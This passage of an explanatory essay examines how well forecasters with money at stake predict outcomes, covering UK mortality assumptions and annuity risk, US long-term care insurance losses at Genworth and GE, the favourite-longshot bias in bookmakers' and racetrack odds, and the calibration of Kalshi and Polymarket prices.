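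The newest CMI model, released in March 2026, adds about eight weeks to the life expectancy of a 65-year-old man and six weeks to that of a woman. The consultancy WTW estimates that adopting the model raises a pension scheme's liabilities by around 0.5%, according to Pensions Age's *Updated CMI model to lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes*.

The official long-term assumption for mortality improvement has moved much less. The ONS assumed 1.2% a year from 2010, then cut the rate to 1.1%. By then, improvements had fallen short of the old figure for more than ten years, as the Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections* acknowledged. In April 2026 the ONS kept 1.1% but, on the advice of its expert panel, raised the rate in its optimistic scenario from 1.5% to 1.9%. The pessimistic scenario uses 0.5%. A girl born in 2024 can expect to live to 87.1 in the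 pessimistic scenario, 90.2 in the central one and 94.0 in the optimistic one. Changing this one rate produces a range of almost seven years, and the ONS does not treat the two outer scenarios as limits.

### Who loses when people live longer than expected

A life insurer loses money when customers die earlier than expected, because it pays claims sooner and collects fewer premiums, while an annuity seller loses money when customers live longer than expected. If a customer buys an income of £10,000 a year and lives for 22 years instead of the expected 20, the seller pays out £20,000, or 10%, more than it planned (ignoring interest). A company that sells both products is partly hedged, since a medical advance that costs it money on annuities saves it money on life insurance. The hedge is imperfect because life insurance customers are generally younger than annuity customers, and the two groups'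 death rates can move differently, as they have in Britain since the pandemic.

When government actuaries make errors, taxpayers and pensioners bear the cost, not the actuaries. The British government's pension promises to public employees are worth about £1.3 trillion, and the Government Actuary's Department warns that a small change in the assumed improvement in mortality can add or remove billions of pounds.

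Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of insurers' and the government's forecasting errors, so it is unclear whether insurers forecast better because they bear the cost. A fair comparison would be difficult because insurance customers and members of workplace pension schemes tend to come from less deprived areas, where people live longer and mortality has improved faster. British insurers also rely on much of the same evidence as the government, since the CMI builds its model on ONS data. Insurers have a financial reason to study those data closely, but that doesn't let them see a turning point before the deaths have occurred.

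Money seems to affect how quickly forecasters update. The CMI's subscribers pay for a new version of the model almost every year. The ONS revises its projections about every two years and changes its assumptions only with strong justification, to keep the projections stable and comparable. WTW's *New mortality model will lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes* (2025) reports that insurers often take in new data faster than pension schemes do. Faster updating is not always more accurate. For example, an actuary who reacted fully to the deaths of 2020 would have been wrong by 2024.

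Insurers also build deliberate caution into their figures. A company whose best estimate is that 1,000 people in a group will die next year might set its reserves for 1,050 deaths if the group holds life insurance and for 950 if it holds annuities. If exactly 1,000 die, both figures look wrong, although the best estimate was exactly right. These margins, like the risk load in the price of a catastrophe bond, would be a bias in a forecast, but a reserve is supposed to be sufficient in bad years as well as average ones. A fair test of an actuary's judgement would use the best estimate before any margin.

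Outsiders often cannot see that estimate. British users of the CMI model commonly assume long-term mortality improvement of 1.5% a year, against the ONS's 1.1%. The higher assumption would leave death rates about 10% lower after 25 years. The gap might come from prudence, from the better health of insured people, or from a belief that the ONS is too pessimistic.

Caution can also hide errors. An annuity seller that assumed before 2011 that mortality would keep improving rapidly was wrong, but the error made it money because its customers died sooner than it had planned. It might have lost some business to cheaper rivals, but it would not have faced the large, unexpected claims that force a company to re-examine its assumptions.

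### Long-term care insurance

American insurers had a lot of their own money at stake in long-term care insurance, but their best estimates were badly wrong. The policies, whose sales grew rapidly in the early 1990s, pay for nursing homes, assisted living or care at home. The average buyer is 57, so actuaries need assumptions for more than 50 years ahead (American Academy of Actuaries, *Understanding Premium Rate Increases*). Most claims come decades after the first premium. A similar delay let asbestos losses build up unseen at Lloyd's of London.

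Eaton (2016), in *Long-Term Care Insurance*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, collected the pricing assumptions of six insurers that had sold the cover for at least 15 years. Their averages for new policies changed greatly:

| Assumption | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who cancel each year, in the policy's later years | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Cost of claims (2000 = 100) | 100 | 117 | 154 |
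| Investment return | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Premium (2000 = 100) | 100 | 125 | 215 |

Insurers profit from cancellations, which actuaries call lapses, because a customer who gives up a policy after 15 years has paid premiums at ages when few people claim and will not be covered at the ages when many do. Ignoring deaths, an insurer that starts with 1,000 customers has 492 left after 25 years if 2.8% cancel each year. If only 0.7% cancel, it has 839 left, or 71% more people who may claim. Lower interest rates made this worse, since a dollar of premium invested for 25 years grows to $4.72 at 6.4% but only $3.08 at 4.6%. Customers also lived longer than the actuaries had assumed, so still more of them were insured at the ages when people need care.

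These errors were much too large for a prudent margin to absorb. The six insurers' average risk margin in 2000 was 5.1%, while their estimate of claim costs rose by 54% over the next 14 years.

Actuaries had little relevant evidence when they first priced long-term care insurance. They often took claim rates from surveys of the general population and lapse rates from other kinds of insurance, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Understanding Premium Rate Increases on Private Long-term Care Insurance*. By 2014 insurers had 70 times as much claims experience at the oldest ages as in 2000. The winner's curse probably made the early mistakes worse, since in 2000 the most expensive insurer charged twice as much as the cheapest. Insurers that won customers by charging too little did not discover their mistake for many years.

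Some of the danger was nevertheless foreseeable. Eaton simulated how claims and lapses might differ from the insurers' best estimates, given how little data they had at the time. For policies priced in 2000, Eaton's model gave a 40% chance that the industry would need to raise premiums, even if interest rates did not fall. Insurers then regarded the product as fairly safe and aimed for a return of only 10% a year. The 40% figure depends on judgements that Eaton's team made 15 years later. Eaton was also trying to persuade insurers and sales agents to return to the market, which is a reason for caution about the model's estimate of only a 10% chance for policies priced in 2014.

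Insurers passed part of the cost of their actuaries' errors on to customers, many of whom were by then too old to buy a replacement policy. They had marketed the premiums as level for life but had not guaranteed them, and with regulators' approval they raised them, sometimes by 25% to 100% in a single year. The Academy argues that companies would never have offered the cover without the right to raise premiums.

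The insurers' own share was still large. By January 2018 they had taken $10.5bn of pre-tax charges to increase their reserves for future claims, according to Evercore ISI analysts cited in Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* (2018). Genworth, one of the largest sellers, had lost $2.5bn on its older policies since 2006. The company as a whole made net losses of $844m in the third quarter of 2014 and $760m in the fourth, as it reviewed its assumptions (*Genworth Financial Outlines Restructuring Plan* (2015)).

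The biggest surprise came from General Electric, which had reinsured about 300,000 policies sold by other companies. In January 2018 it announced a pre-tax charge of $9.5bn and said it would add about $15bn, or roughly $50,000 per policy, to its insurance reserves over seven years (GE, 2018). The two figures differ mainly because regulators require insurers to assume adverse conditions when they set reserves, and shareholder accounts do not include that margin.

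GE left most of its assumptions unchanged while Genworth, which it had spun off in 2004, revised its own. Some employees knew that the business was in bad shape, according to ThinkAdvisor's *GE's Surprise $15 Billion Shortfall Was 14 Years in the Making* (2018). Executives resisted selling it even when bankers encouraged them to, and a sale would have forced GE to report a huge loss immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that GE had lowered its projections of claim costs from 2015 to 2017, when actual costs were rising, without telling investors how uncertain the new estimates were. GE paid a $200m penalty for this and for misleading statements about its power business, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020)). GE would eventually have to pay the claims whatever it forecast,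 but low forecasts kept its reported profits up in the meantime.

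## Bookmakers' odds and the favourite-longshot bias

A long-term care insurer may wait decades to learn whether it judged a risk correctly, while a bookmaker usually finds out the same day. Large bookmakers set odds on thousands of football matches a year, and anyone can compare past odds with the results. But odds, like premiums, are prices, and a bookmaker may profit by posting odds that differ from its own estimate of the probabilities.

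### From odds to probabilities

European bookmakers mostly quote decimal odds, which give the payout on a winning £1 bet, including the stake. At odds of 4.00, a bettor breaks even if the bet wins one time in four, so dividing 1 by the odds gives an implied probability, here 25%.

Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.40 on a home win, 4.75 on a draw and 7.00 on an away win. The implied probabilities are 71.4%, 21.1% and 14.3%, which add up to 106.8%. True probabilities would add up to 100%, because exactly one of the three results must happen. The extra 6.8 points are the overround, the source of the bookmaker's margin. To be certain of getting £100 back, a bettor would have to stake £71.43, £21.05 and £14.29 on the three results, a total of £106.77, and would lose 6.3% of the money staked.

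The simplest way to remove the overround, normalisation, divides each implied probability by their sum. It assumes that the bookmaker takes the same margin on every result. The economist Hyun Song Shin proposed a method that assumes a larger margin on unlikely results, because a bookmaker fears paying out at long odds to insiders who already know who will win. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, give the formula:

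p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)b²/B) − z] ÷ 2(1 − z)

Here b is the implied probability of a result, B is the sum of the implied probabilities, and z is the share of the betting money that belongs to insiders. Nobody observes z, so the analyst picks the value that makes the three calculated probabilities add up to 100%. For this match, z is about 3.5%.

| Result | Odds | Implied probability | Normalised | Shin's method |
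|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.40 | 71.4% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Draw | 4.75 | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Away win | 7.00 | 14.3% | 13.4% | 12.4% |
| Total | | 106.8% | 100% | 100% |

The two methods' estimates always differ by less than two percentage points, but they imply very different losses for bettors. The average loss is 6.3% on each of the three bets if the normalised figures are right, but 4% on the home team and 13% on the away team if Shin's are right.

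### How accurate the odds are

In *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (2026), the economist Karl Whelan used results from 11 European countries to compare bookmakers' odds with the Elo system, a statistical model that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every team starts with 1,500 points and gains or loses points after each match, depending on how far the result differed from the result expected from the ratings. A team rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If it wins, it gains 27 × (1 − 0.76), or about 6 points. If it loses, it drops about 21.

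The Elo ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results, and the normalised odds explained 12.1%. Both figures are low because luck decides so many football matches. When Whelan added the ratings to the odds, the explained variation rose by only 0.03 percentage points, so the odds already contained nearly all the useful information in the ratings. They also contained other information, probably including news of injuries. Elo is a fairly weak benchmark, though, since it uses only past results, and bookmakers may have better models of their own.

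Bookmakers faced a harder test during the Covid pandemic, when teams played in empty stadiums and there was almost no past data on such matches. Playing at home had previously been worth about a quarter of a goal, and the bookmakers' prices implied that this advantage had halved. The first few results suggested a different figure, but over more matches the actual change was almost exactly what the bookmakers had estimated.

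Some bookmakers draw on the judgement of professional gamblers by accepting their large bets and adjusting the odds in response. Whelan also found that odds on English football and American basketball predicted results a little better as the start of the game approached, even in the final hour.

Bookmakers' odds are informative, but the normalised probabilities that people usually calculate from them systematically overstate the chances of longshots and understate those of favourites. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, sorted the bets on 84,230 football matches into ten equal groups, from least to most likely to win. The least likely group lost 17% of the money staked and the most likely group lost 2%. Bets in the least likely group had an average normalised probability of 14%, but a 17% loss means that they won only about 12% of the time. Those in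 the most likely group had an average of 63% and won about 66% of the time. In professional tennis, the least likely group lost 23% and the most likely group lost 3%.

### Racetracks and the favourite-longshot bias

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Griffith reported the same pattern at American racetracks, where horses with short odds won more often than the odds implied and horses with long odds won less often (Whelan 2026, *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*). Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias.

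At these tracks, the odds come from how bettors divide their money, not from a bookmaker. Under the pari-mutuel system, all bets go into a pool, the track takes a cut, and those who backed the winner share the rest. If bettors stake $1,000 and the track keeps 10%, there is $900 to share. If $450 of the bets were on the winner, each of those dollars returns $2.

In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers calculated the returns on 5.6 million starts by American racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Racetracks quote fractional odds, so a winning $1 bet at 4/1 earns a profit of $4.

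| Bets | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | 5.5% |
| Horses at odds from 4/1 to 9/1 | 18% |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | 61% |
| Horses picked at random | 23% |

Bettors who back horses at 100/1 break even if one in 101 wins. If they lost 61% of the money they staked, about one in 259 would be winning.

Snowberg and Wolfers found similar losses in Australia and in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. Studies of about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan are among the few that found no bias. The bias did not give bettors an easy way to make money, because bets on favourites also lost money on average.

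### Bettors who love risk or misjudge it

Some economists think people bet on longshots because they enjoy risk. Such bettors know that a 100/1 horse is poor value and accept the expected loss for the chance of a big win. Others think bettors overestimate small probabilities, as people often do in psychology experiments. Data on simple bets cannot settle the argument, because some degree of enthusiasm for risk could fully explain any pattern of losses across the odds, and so could some degree of misjudgement.

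Snowberg and Wolfers distinguished between the theories by looking at compound bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first two horses in the right order. Suppose bettors accept odds of 4/1 on one horse to win, and would accept 8/1 on another to come second behind it. Bettors who misjudge probabilities but don't care about risk treat the exacta as two bets in a row. A dollar becomes $5 and then $45, so they want odds of 44/1. Bettors who love risk will accept lower odds, because the combined bet is riskier than either part. With the degree of risk-love that Snowberg and Wolfers found roughly fits the simple bets, they would accept about 35/1.

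The prices of exactas and two other kinds of compound bet were closer to the predictions of the misjudgement theory. This is good evidence against risk-love, at least at American racetracks. It is weaker evidence that individual bettors misjudge small probabilities, since Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that other theories, including some in which bettors have different information, make similar predictions.

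One such theory doesn't require the average bettor to be biased. The economist Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977 that disagreement among bettors is enough. Suppose a favourite has a 70% chance of beating its only rival, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half the bettors would back the favourite and half the longshot. But a pool with equal money on both sides pays the same on both, and at those odds bettors would want the favourite. The pool settles where the share of bettors who prefer the favourite equals its share of the money. If the track takes no cut, that happens with two-thirds of the money on the favourite, at decimal odds of 1.50 against a fair 1.43, and one-third on the longshot, at 3.00 against a fair 3.33. The favourite's backers then gain 5% on average and the longshot's backers lose 10%, although the crowd's average estimate was exactly right.

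### Bookmakers' fear of insiders and large payouts

Bettors' tastes and mistakes don't fully explain the bias when a bookmaker sets the odds. If customers will accept a 17% loss on longshots, a rival could offer them a 10% loss and take the business. A full explanation must also account for why rivals don't do this, or why they would lose money if they did.

Shin attributed the bias to bettors with inside information. Koning and Zijm found that his method gave unbiased probabilities for the English Premier League, though in Spain's La Liga favourites still won more often than either method implied. Shin's formula can be useful even if his explanation is wrong, and Whelan's paper on inside information gives reasons to doubt the explanation. In Shin's 1991 model, a larger number of insiders lowers the odds on both teams but does not change the ratio between them. The bias comes from disagreement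 among the other bettors. Shin assumed that they know nothing about the teams, so their estimates of a team's chance of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Whelan replaced this with a crowd whose estimates centre on the truth. Adding insiders then worsened the bias only slightly, and above a fairly low number of them the bookmaker could not make a profit and would close. In a later model of Shin's, insiders do cause the bias, but the model assumes that the number of bets does not depend on the odds, which Whelan considers unrealistic. If insiders were the main cause, the bias in so many sports would also suggest that corruption is common in high-profile matches. For the match in the table above, Shin's method implies that 3.5% of the money bet comes from people who already know the result.

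Bookmakers might also dislike risk. Whelan's *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (2023) shows how this could produce the bias even if bookmakers compete. An equal margin on both teams drives away more of the favourite's backers than the longshot's. Suppose the favourite's chance is 80%, bettors' estimates range evenly from 70% to 90%, and the bookmaker takes 5%. Only the 29% of bettors who put the favourite's chance above 84.2% will back it, while the roughly 45% who put it below 78.9% will back the longshot. The bookmaker therefore holds more bets on the longshot, and its profit on each of them varies more. If it dislikes that variation, it will shorten the odds on the longshot and lengthen those on the favourite.

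This is a kind of risk load, like the one in the price of a catastrophe bond. It may account for part of the bias, since Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, say that retail bookmakers seem to limit their exposure. But a bookmaker's risk load should be small because, unlike a reinsurer of Florida hurricanes, it can spread its risk over thousands of unrelated matches.

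### Disagreement and market power

Hegarty, a former bookmaker, and Whelan argue that the bias results mainly from weak competition. Firms with market power charge more to customers who are less sensitive to price, and longshot bettors are less sensitive to the odds.

Whelan illustrates this in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* with a match in which, ignoring draws, Manchester City have an 80% chance of winning and Burnley have 20%. The break-even odds are 1.25 on City and 5.00 on Burnley. Suppose each side's keenest fans overestimate their team's chance by 10 percentage points. City's fans, who put their team's chance at 90%, will accept odds as low as 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9), 11% below break-even. Burnley's fans, who put theirs at 30%, will accept 3.33 (1 ÷ 0.3), 33% below break-even. The same error lowers Burnley's odds more because 10 points is half of Burnley's true chance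 but only an eighth of City's.

A bookmaker with no competitors would not push the odds quite that far, because only the most optimistic fans would still bet. Suppose bettors' estimates are spread evenly within σ of the true probability p. At odds of O, people bet if they think the chance is above 1/O, so the number of bets is proportional to p + σ − 1/O. The bookmaker keeps an average of 1 − pO from each £1 bet. Ignoring its running costs, its profit is the product of the two, which is highest at

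O = 1 ÷ √(p(p + σ))

With σ at 10 points, the best odds for the bookmaker are 1.18 on City and 4.08 on Burnley. City's backers lose an average of 6% of their stakes, and Burnley's lose 18%. With more competition, the odds would move towards 1.25 and 5.00, each reduced by the same percentage margin.

The pattern of losses in the football data broadly fits this model. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, extended the comparison to more than 150,000 matches and found the same result. But many theories predict that bets on longshots lose more, so this agreement doesn't show which theory is correct.

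The prediction about draws is more distinctive, because it would not follow if losses depended only on how unlikely a bet is to win. In an evenly matched game, some bettors favour the home team and others the away team, but they roughly agree about the chance of a draw. Since the bookmaker exploits disagreement, a bet on the draw should lose less than a bet on a team with the same chance of winning. In mismatches, almost everyone agrees that the weaker team will not win, but they disagree about whether it can hold out for a draw, so bets on the draw should lose more. Hegarty and Whelan found both effects.

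They also compared two ways of betting on the same matches. In an Asian handicap bet, the bookmaker subtracts goals from the stronger team's score. With a handicap of 1.5, a bet on the stronger team wins only if it wins by at least two goals. Bookmakers who specialise in these bets compete on price, spend little on advertising and make their money from a large volume of bets at low margins. Ordinary bets on a home win, away win or draw belong mostly to retail firms, which compete through marketing and promotions. Average losses in the 84,230 matches were:

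| Chance of the bet winning | Ordinary match bets | Asian handicap bets |
|---|---|---|
| About 26% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| About 48% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

The bias disappears in the more competitive market, where the less likely bets lose slightly less than the others. Bookmakers' lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference between the markets, because the difference appears even when the same bookmakers quote both kinds of odds on the same games (Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*).

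This comparison supports the argument about competition but does not quite prove it. Professional gamblers favour the Asian handicap market and may be less prone to overrating longshots than a high-street bookmaker's customers. The market also has few extreme longshots, where the bias in ordinary bets is largest.

The American evidence can also be read in more than one way. Tobias Moskowitz and Kaushik Vasudevan studied 36,609 college and professional basketball and football games and found the bias in bets on who would win, but not in bets in which the underdog receives extra points to make the contest roughly even. They concluded that bettors like the risk of longshots. Whelan (2026), in *Betting with a Point Spread*, replies that the disagreement model predicts the same pattern, since there is no longshot to exploit when two bets are evenly matched, and that risk-loving bettors should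 also have produced a bias in the Asian handicap market. Whelan also found no bias in American bookmakers' odds on who will win professional basketball and baseball games. He suggests that firms offer competitive odds on these sports because they have games almost every night and keep customers coming back. This is plausible, but he proposed it to explain the exception only after finding it.

Bookmakers' market power cannot fully explain the favourite-longshot bias, since the bias also appears in racetrack pools, which have no bookmaker. Disagreement among bettors could be the cause common to both. It affects the odds directly in a pool, but affects a bookmaker's odds only if competition is weak.

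### Betting against the customers' biases

Many people believe that a bookmaker adjusts its odds until the bets on each side balance, then collects its commission whoever wins. If that were true, the odds would be evidence of what bettors believe rather than of the bookmaker's own estimate, and the bookmaker would have no stake in the outcome.

Steven Levitt tested this with the National Football League in *How Do Markets Function?* (2002). American bookmakers usually give the weaker team a head start, called the point spread, so that a bet on either team should win about half the time. A bettor risks $110 to win $100, and so needs to win 52.4% of bets to break even. Levitt had 19,770 picks against the spread by 285 people in a season-long contest at an online bookmaker. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on the same team. The imbalance was predictable because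 contestants liked favourites, especially those playing away from home. Away favourites drew 68.2% of the picks in their games, but only 47.8% of those picks won.

Levitt concluded that bookmakers knew about this preference and set spreads slightly too hard for the favourites. If contestants win half their bets, the bookmaker earns an average of $5.00 on a $110 bet. With the skewed spreads, contestants won 49.45% of the time, which would raise the average profit by 23%, to $6.16. The bookmaker takes some risk on each game, but Levitt estimated that it would lose money in fewer than one season in a hundred.

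The picks were contest entries that all counted equally, so they might not have matched the money people actually bet. Paul and Weinbach, in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, later used the percentages of dollars that customers bet on each team and reached the same conclusion. The economist Koleman Strumpf, in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, examined the records of six New York bookmakers arrested between 1995 and 2000. One often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets, as Whelan notes in *The Balanced Book Myth*.

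Bookmakers can profit even when some of their odds favour the bettor. Levitt found that away favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time over 21 seasons, so a $110 bet on their opponents won 53.3% of the time and made the bettor about $2 on average. The same bet on the away favourite earned the bookmaker about $12. If two-thirds of customers chose the away favourites, as in Levitt's contest, the bookmaker came out well ahead. A bookmaker's odds on one team therefore reveal less about its estimate than an insurer's price does, because the bookmaker can make its profit on the other team.

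### What happens to customers who win

A bookmaker that skews its odds can lose money to anyone who knows the true probabilities. Levitt found little sign that any of the contestants could beat the spread consistently, but a few skilled bettors with a lot of money could still cause the bookmaker large losses.

Retail bookmakers in Europe deal with this by limiting how much successful customers can bet, and they sometimes ban them altogether. Hegarty and Whelan report that people who take the best odds on a price-comparison site often find that they can stake only small amounts, and that a customer who bets only at the best available odds may lose the account. This helps explain how the favourite-longshot bias can last when there are dozens of bookmakers to choose from. The firms appear to compete on price, but the customers who would force them to do so can't bet enough to matter. (Bias can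 survive without such limits too, as on the Betfair exchange, where Whelan found that longshot bets made late in matches lose heavily.)

Restricting winning customers also removes a source of information, because a skilled customer's bet is a sign that the odds are wrong. The low-margin bookmakers that dominate the Asian handicap market accept these bets and use them to correct their odds. One of these firms, Pinnacle, sells its probability estimates to retail bookmakers.

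A retail firm can therefore have an accurate estimate of Burnley's chances and still offer odds far worse than that estimate would justify. It has good reason to pay for the information behind the estimate, because setting odds without it would expose the firm to losses. How much of that information reaches the public through the odds depends on competition. If rivals can attract the firm's customers with better odds, it has to keep its own close to the true probabilities. Otherwise, its odds also reflect how much customers are willing to lose.

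## Betting exchanges and prediction markets

Customers of a betting exchange bet against one another, so the operator has no reason to restrict those who win. Customers set the prices among themselves, and the operator takes a fee whoever is right. Betfair runs a large exchange for sport. Prediction markets apply the same design to almost any question with a checkable answer, such as who will win an election. The two leading ones are Kalshi, which has held a US federal licence since 2020, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Sport still accounts for about 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026).

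### How traders set a price

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a Kalshi market on whether monthly US inflation for April would be above 0.3%. On 7 May 2025, six days before the figures were released, a trader could buy a Yes contract for 32 cents or a No contract for 72 cents. The two prices add up to 104 cents. The extra 4 cents resembles a bookmaker's overround, except that it goes to other traders.

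A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could offer 30 and wait for someone to buy the other side at 70. Kalshi calls the trader who posts an offer the maker and the one who accepts it the taker. Until April 2025 it charged only takers, at most about 1.75 cents a contract.

If the true chance of inflation above 0.3% had been 50%, anyone who knew this could have bought at 32 cents and made an average of about 16 cents a contract after the fee. These purchases would have used up the cheapest offers and pushed the price towards 50 cents.

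### The marginal trader

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the "marginal trader hypothesis", which holds that a market with enough traders tends to produce unbiased estimates even when most individuals are biased. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a team wins, the team has a 40% chance, and 900 fans each want to buy ten contracts at 60 cents. One informed trader can sell them all 9,000 by putting up 40 cents per contract, or $3,600, and will make $1,800 on average. If several informed traders compete for that profit, the price falls towards 40 cents, however many fans there are.

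*Prediction Without Markets* adds that if a poll of experts were regularly more accurate than the market, someone could trade on the poll's results until the market price matched the poll.

This argument holds only if informed people have money to bet, trading costs are smaller than the pricing error, and the payout comes soon enough to be worth the wait. Traders can leave even a certain profit uncollected. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Rothschild and Pennock found the same contract on Mitt Romney at 19.6 cents on Betfair and 29.8 cents on Intrade. A trader who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would have put up 89.8 cents for a guaranteed dollar, a return of 11% before fees.

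Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises a recent study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7bn of trading. About 3% of the accounts earned persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the eventual outcome. The other accounts' losses funded those profits. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more cautious about calling this skill. They found only modest persistence in monthly performance and thought that sample selection might explain it.

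### Accuracy by subject and time

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices on 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and the average error shrank each day as the closing date approached, with a steep drop on the last day.

The largest calibration study is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the equation

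log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a is zero and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before closing, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives 4.71, which is a probability of about 83%.

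Applying the same calculation to Le's other estimates, with a set to zero, shows what a 70-cent price on Kalshi has meant:

| Subject | Last hour | A week to a month before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

Prices were therefore most accurate near the end, except in weather markets, where late prices were too extreme. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* found a similar error on Polymarket, where traders overpaid for favourites in the final 12 hours.

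Prices were by far the least accurate for politics. Weighted by contracts traded, political prices on Kalshi differed from the actual frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 for sport. But many political contracts depend on the same election, so thousands of trades may provide only one independent piece of evidence. Le estimated that about half of the variation in b across subjects, times and trade sizes was noise.

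### How overpriced cheap contracts are

Buyers of Kalshi contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The errors in probability were much smaller, because a small error is a large fraction of a low price. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains about 3%.

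Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Their estimate of the return on contracts below 10 cents depended on how they averaged it:

| Averaging method | Return on contracts below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
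| Every event counts equally | +4.1% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Cheap contracts did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money, which explains why the first two figures are negative. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3% loss runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Buyers of political longshots lost 46% of the money they spent and buyers of cryptocurrency longshots lost 13%, while buyers of sports longshots seem to have made money.

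The dollar-weighted error was tiny in probability terms. The figures imply that buyers paid an average of about 1.2 cents for contracts that won about 1% of the time. That gap would hardly mislead someone using Polymarket to judge whether an event is unlikely, though errors may be larger on particular subjects.

### Volume and the people who lose

On Kalshi, the bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but it was no weaker in the most-traded fifth than in the middle one. If more money brought more informed traders, the most-traded contracts should have been the most accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, prices on trades of more than 100 contracts were less accurate than prices on single-contract trades, although Le could not confirm this on Polymarket.

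An article in Asterisk, written by someone who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, examined 5,703 resolved markets on subjects that might be useful to the public. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. Casual bettors may still improve accuracy indirectly, because the chance to win their money attracts informed bettors. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* examined 13 million Betfair prices and found that tennis odds became less accurate when a football tournament drew bettors away.

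Takers' contracts on Kalshi lost an average of 31% after fees, compared with 10% for makers' contracts. On Polymarket, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, according to Akey and colleagues. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* quotes their finding that the bottom 95% of users made 56% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90, while the top 0.1% of earners made 28% of theirs in those ranges. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that accounts that habitually bought longshots lost at about the same rate as others who bought them, so the losers are not simply a fixed group of longshot enthusiasts.

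### Real money, play money and no money

In the early 2000s, Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a prediction market that used play money. He bet the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine that its forecasts would match those of a real-money exchange, as he recalled in a column on Jewish World Review. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, then compared NewsFutures with the real-money exchange TradeSports on more than 200 games in one American football season and found the play-money prices just as accurate.

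In a comment quoted by Econlib (2017), Servan-Schreiber later suggested that this was because wealth in a play-money market is more closely related to past accuracy. People can bring money from any source to a real-money exchange, but they can become rich on a play-money one only by forecasting well. NewsFutures did give small cash prizes to its best performers, however, so it was not a pure test of forecasting without rewards.

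Football is also an easy subject for play-money markets, since fans study it anyway and the TradeSports prices were public. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events. One explanation is that cash matters more when traders have to seek out the information.

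Forecasters can also do well without a market. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, some participants traded in markets with play money and others simply stated probabilities, which the organisers scored and combined statistically. Atanasov and colleagues found that the two methods were statistically tied. Choosing people with strong records made much more difference. Groups selected from the top 2% of past performers beat ordinary groups three times their size under both methods. In an earlier comparison from the same tournament, which used a different type of market, markets did worse than teams of forecasters when the answer was months away and about as well in the last few weeks.

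Nobody seems to have properly compared today's billion-dollar exchanges with unpaid forecasters. An Asterisk analysis had to leave out the play-money site Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus because too few of their questions matched those on Kalshi and Polymarket. Older evidence suggests that cash isn't necessary for good forecasts, at least on popular subjects, but it doesn't show how much cash helps on obscure ones.

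### Distant and unlikely events

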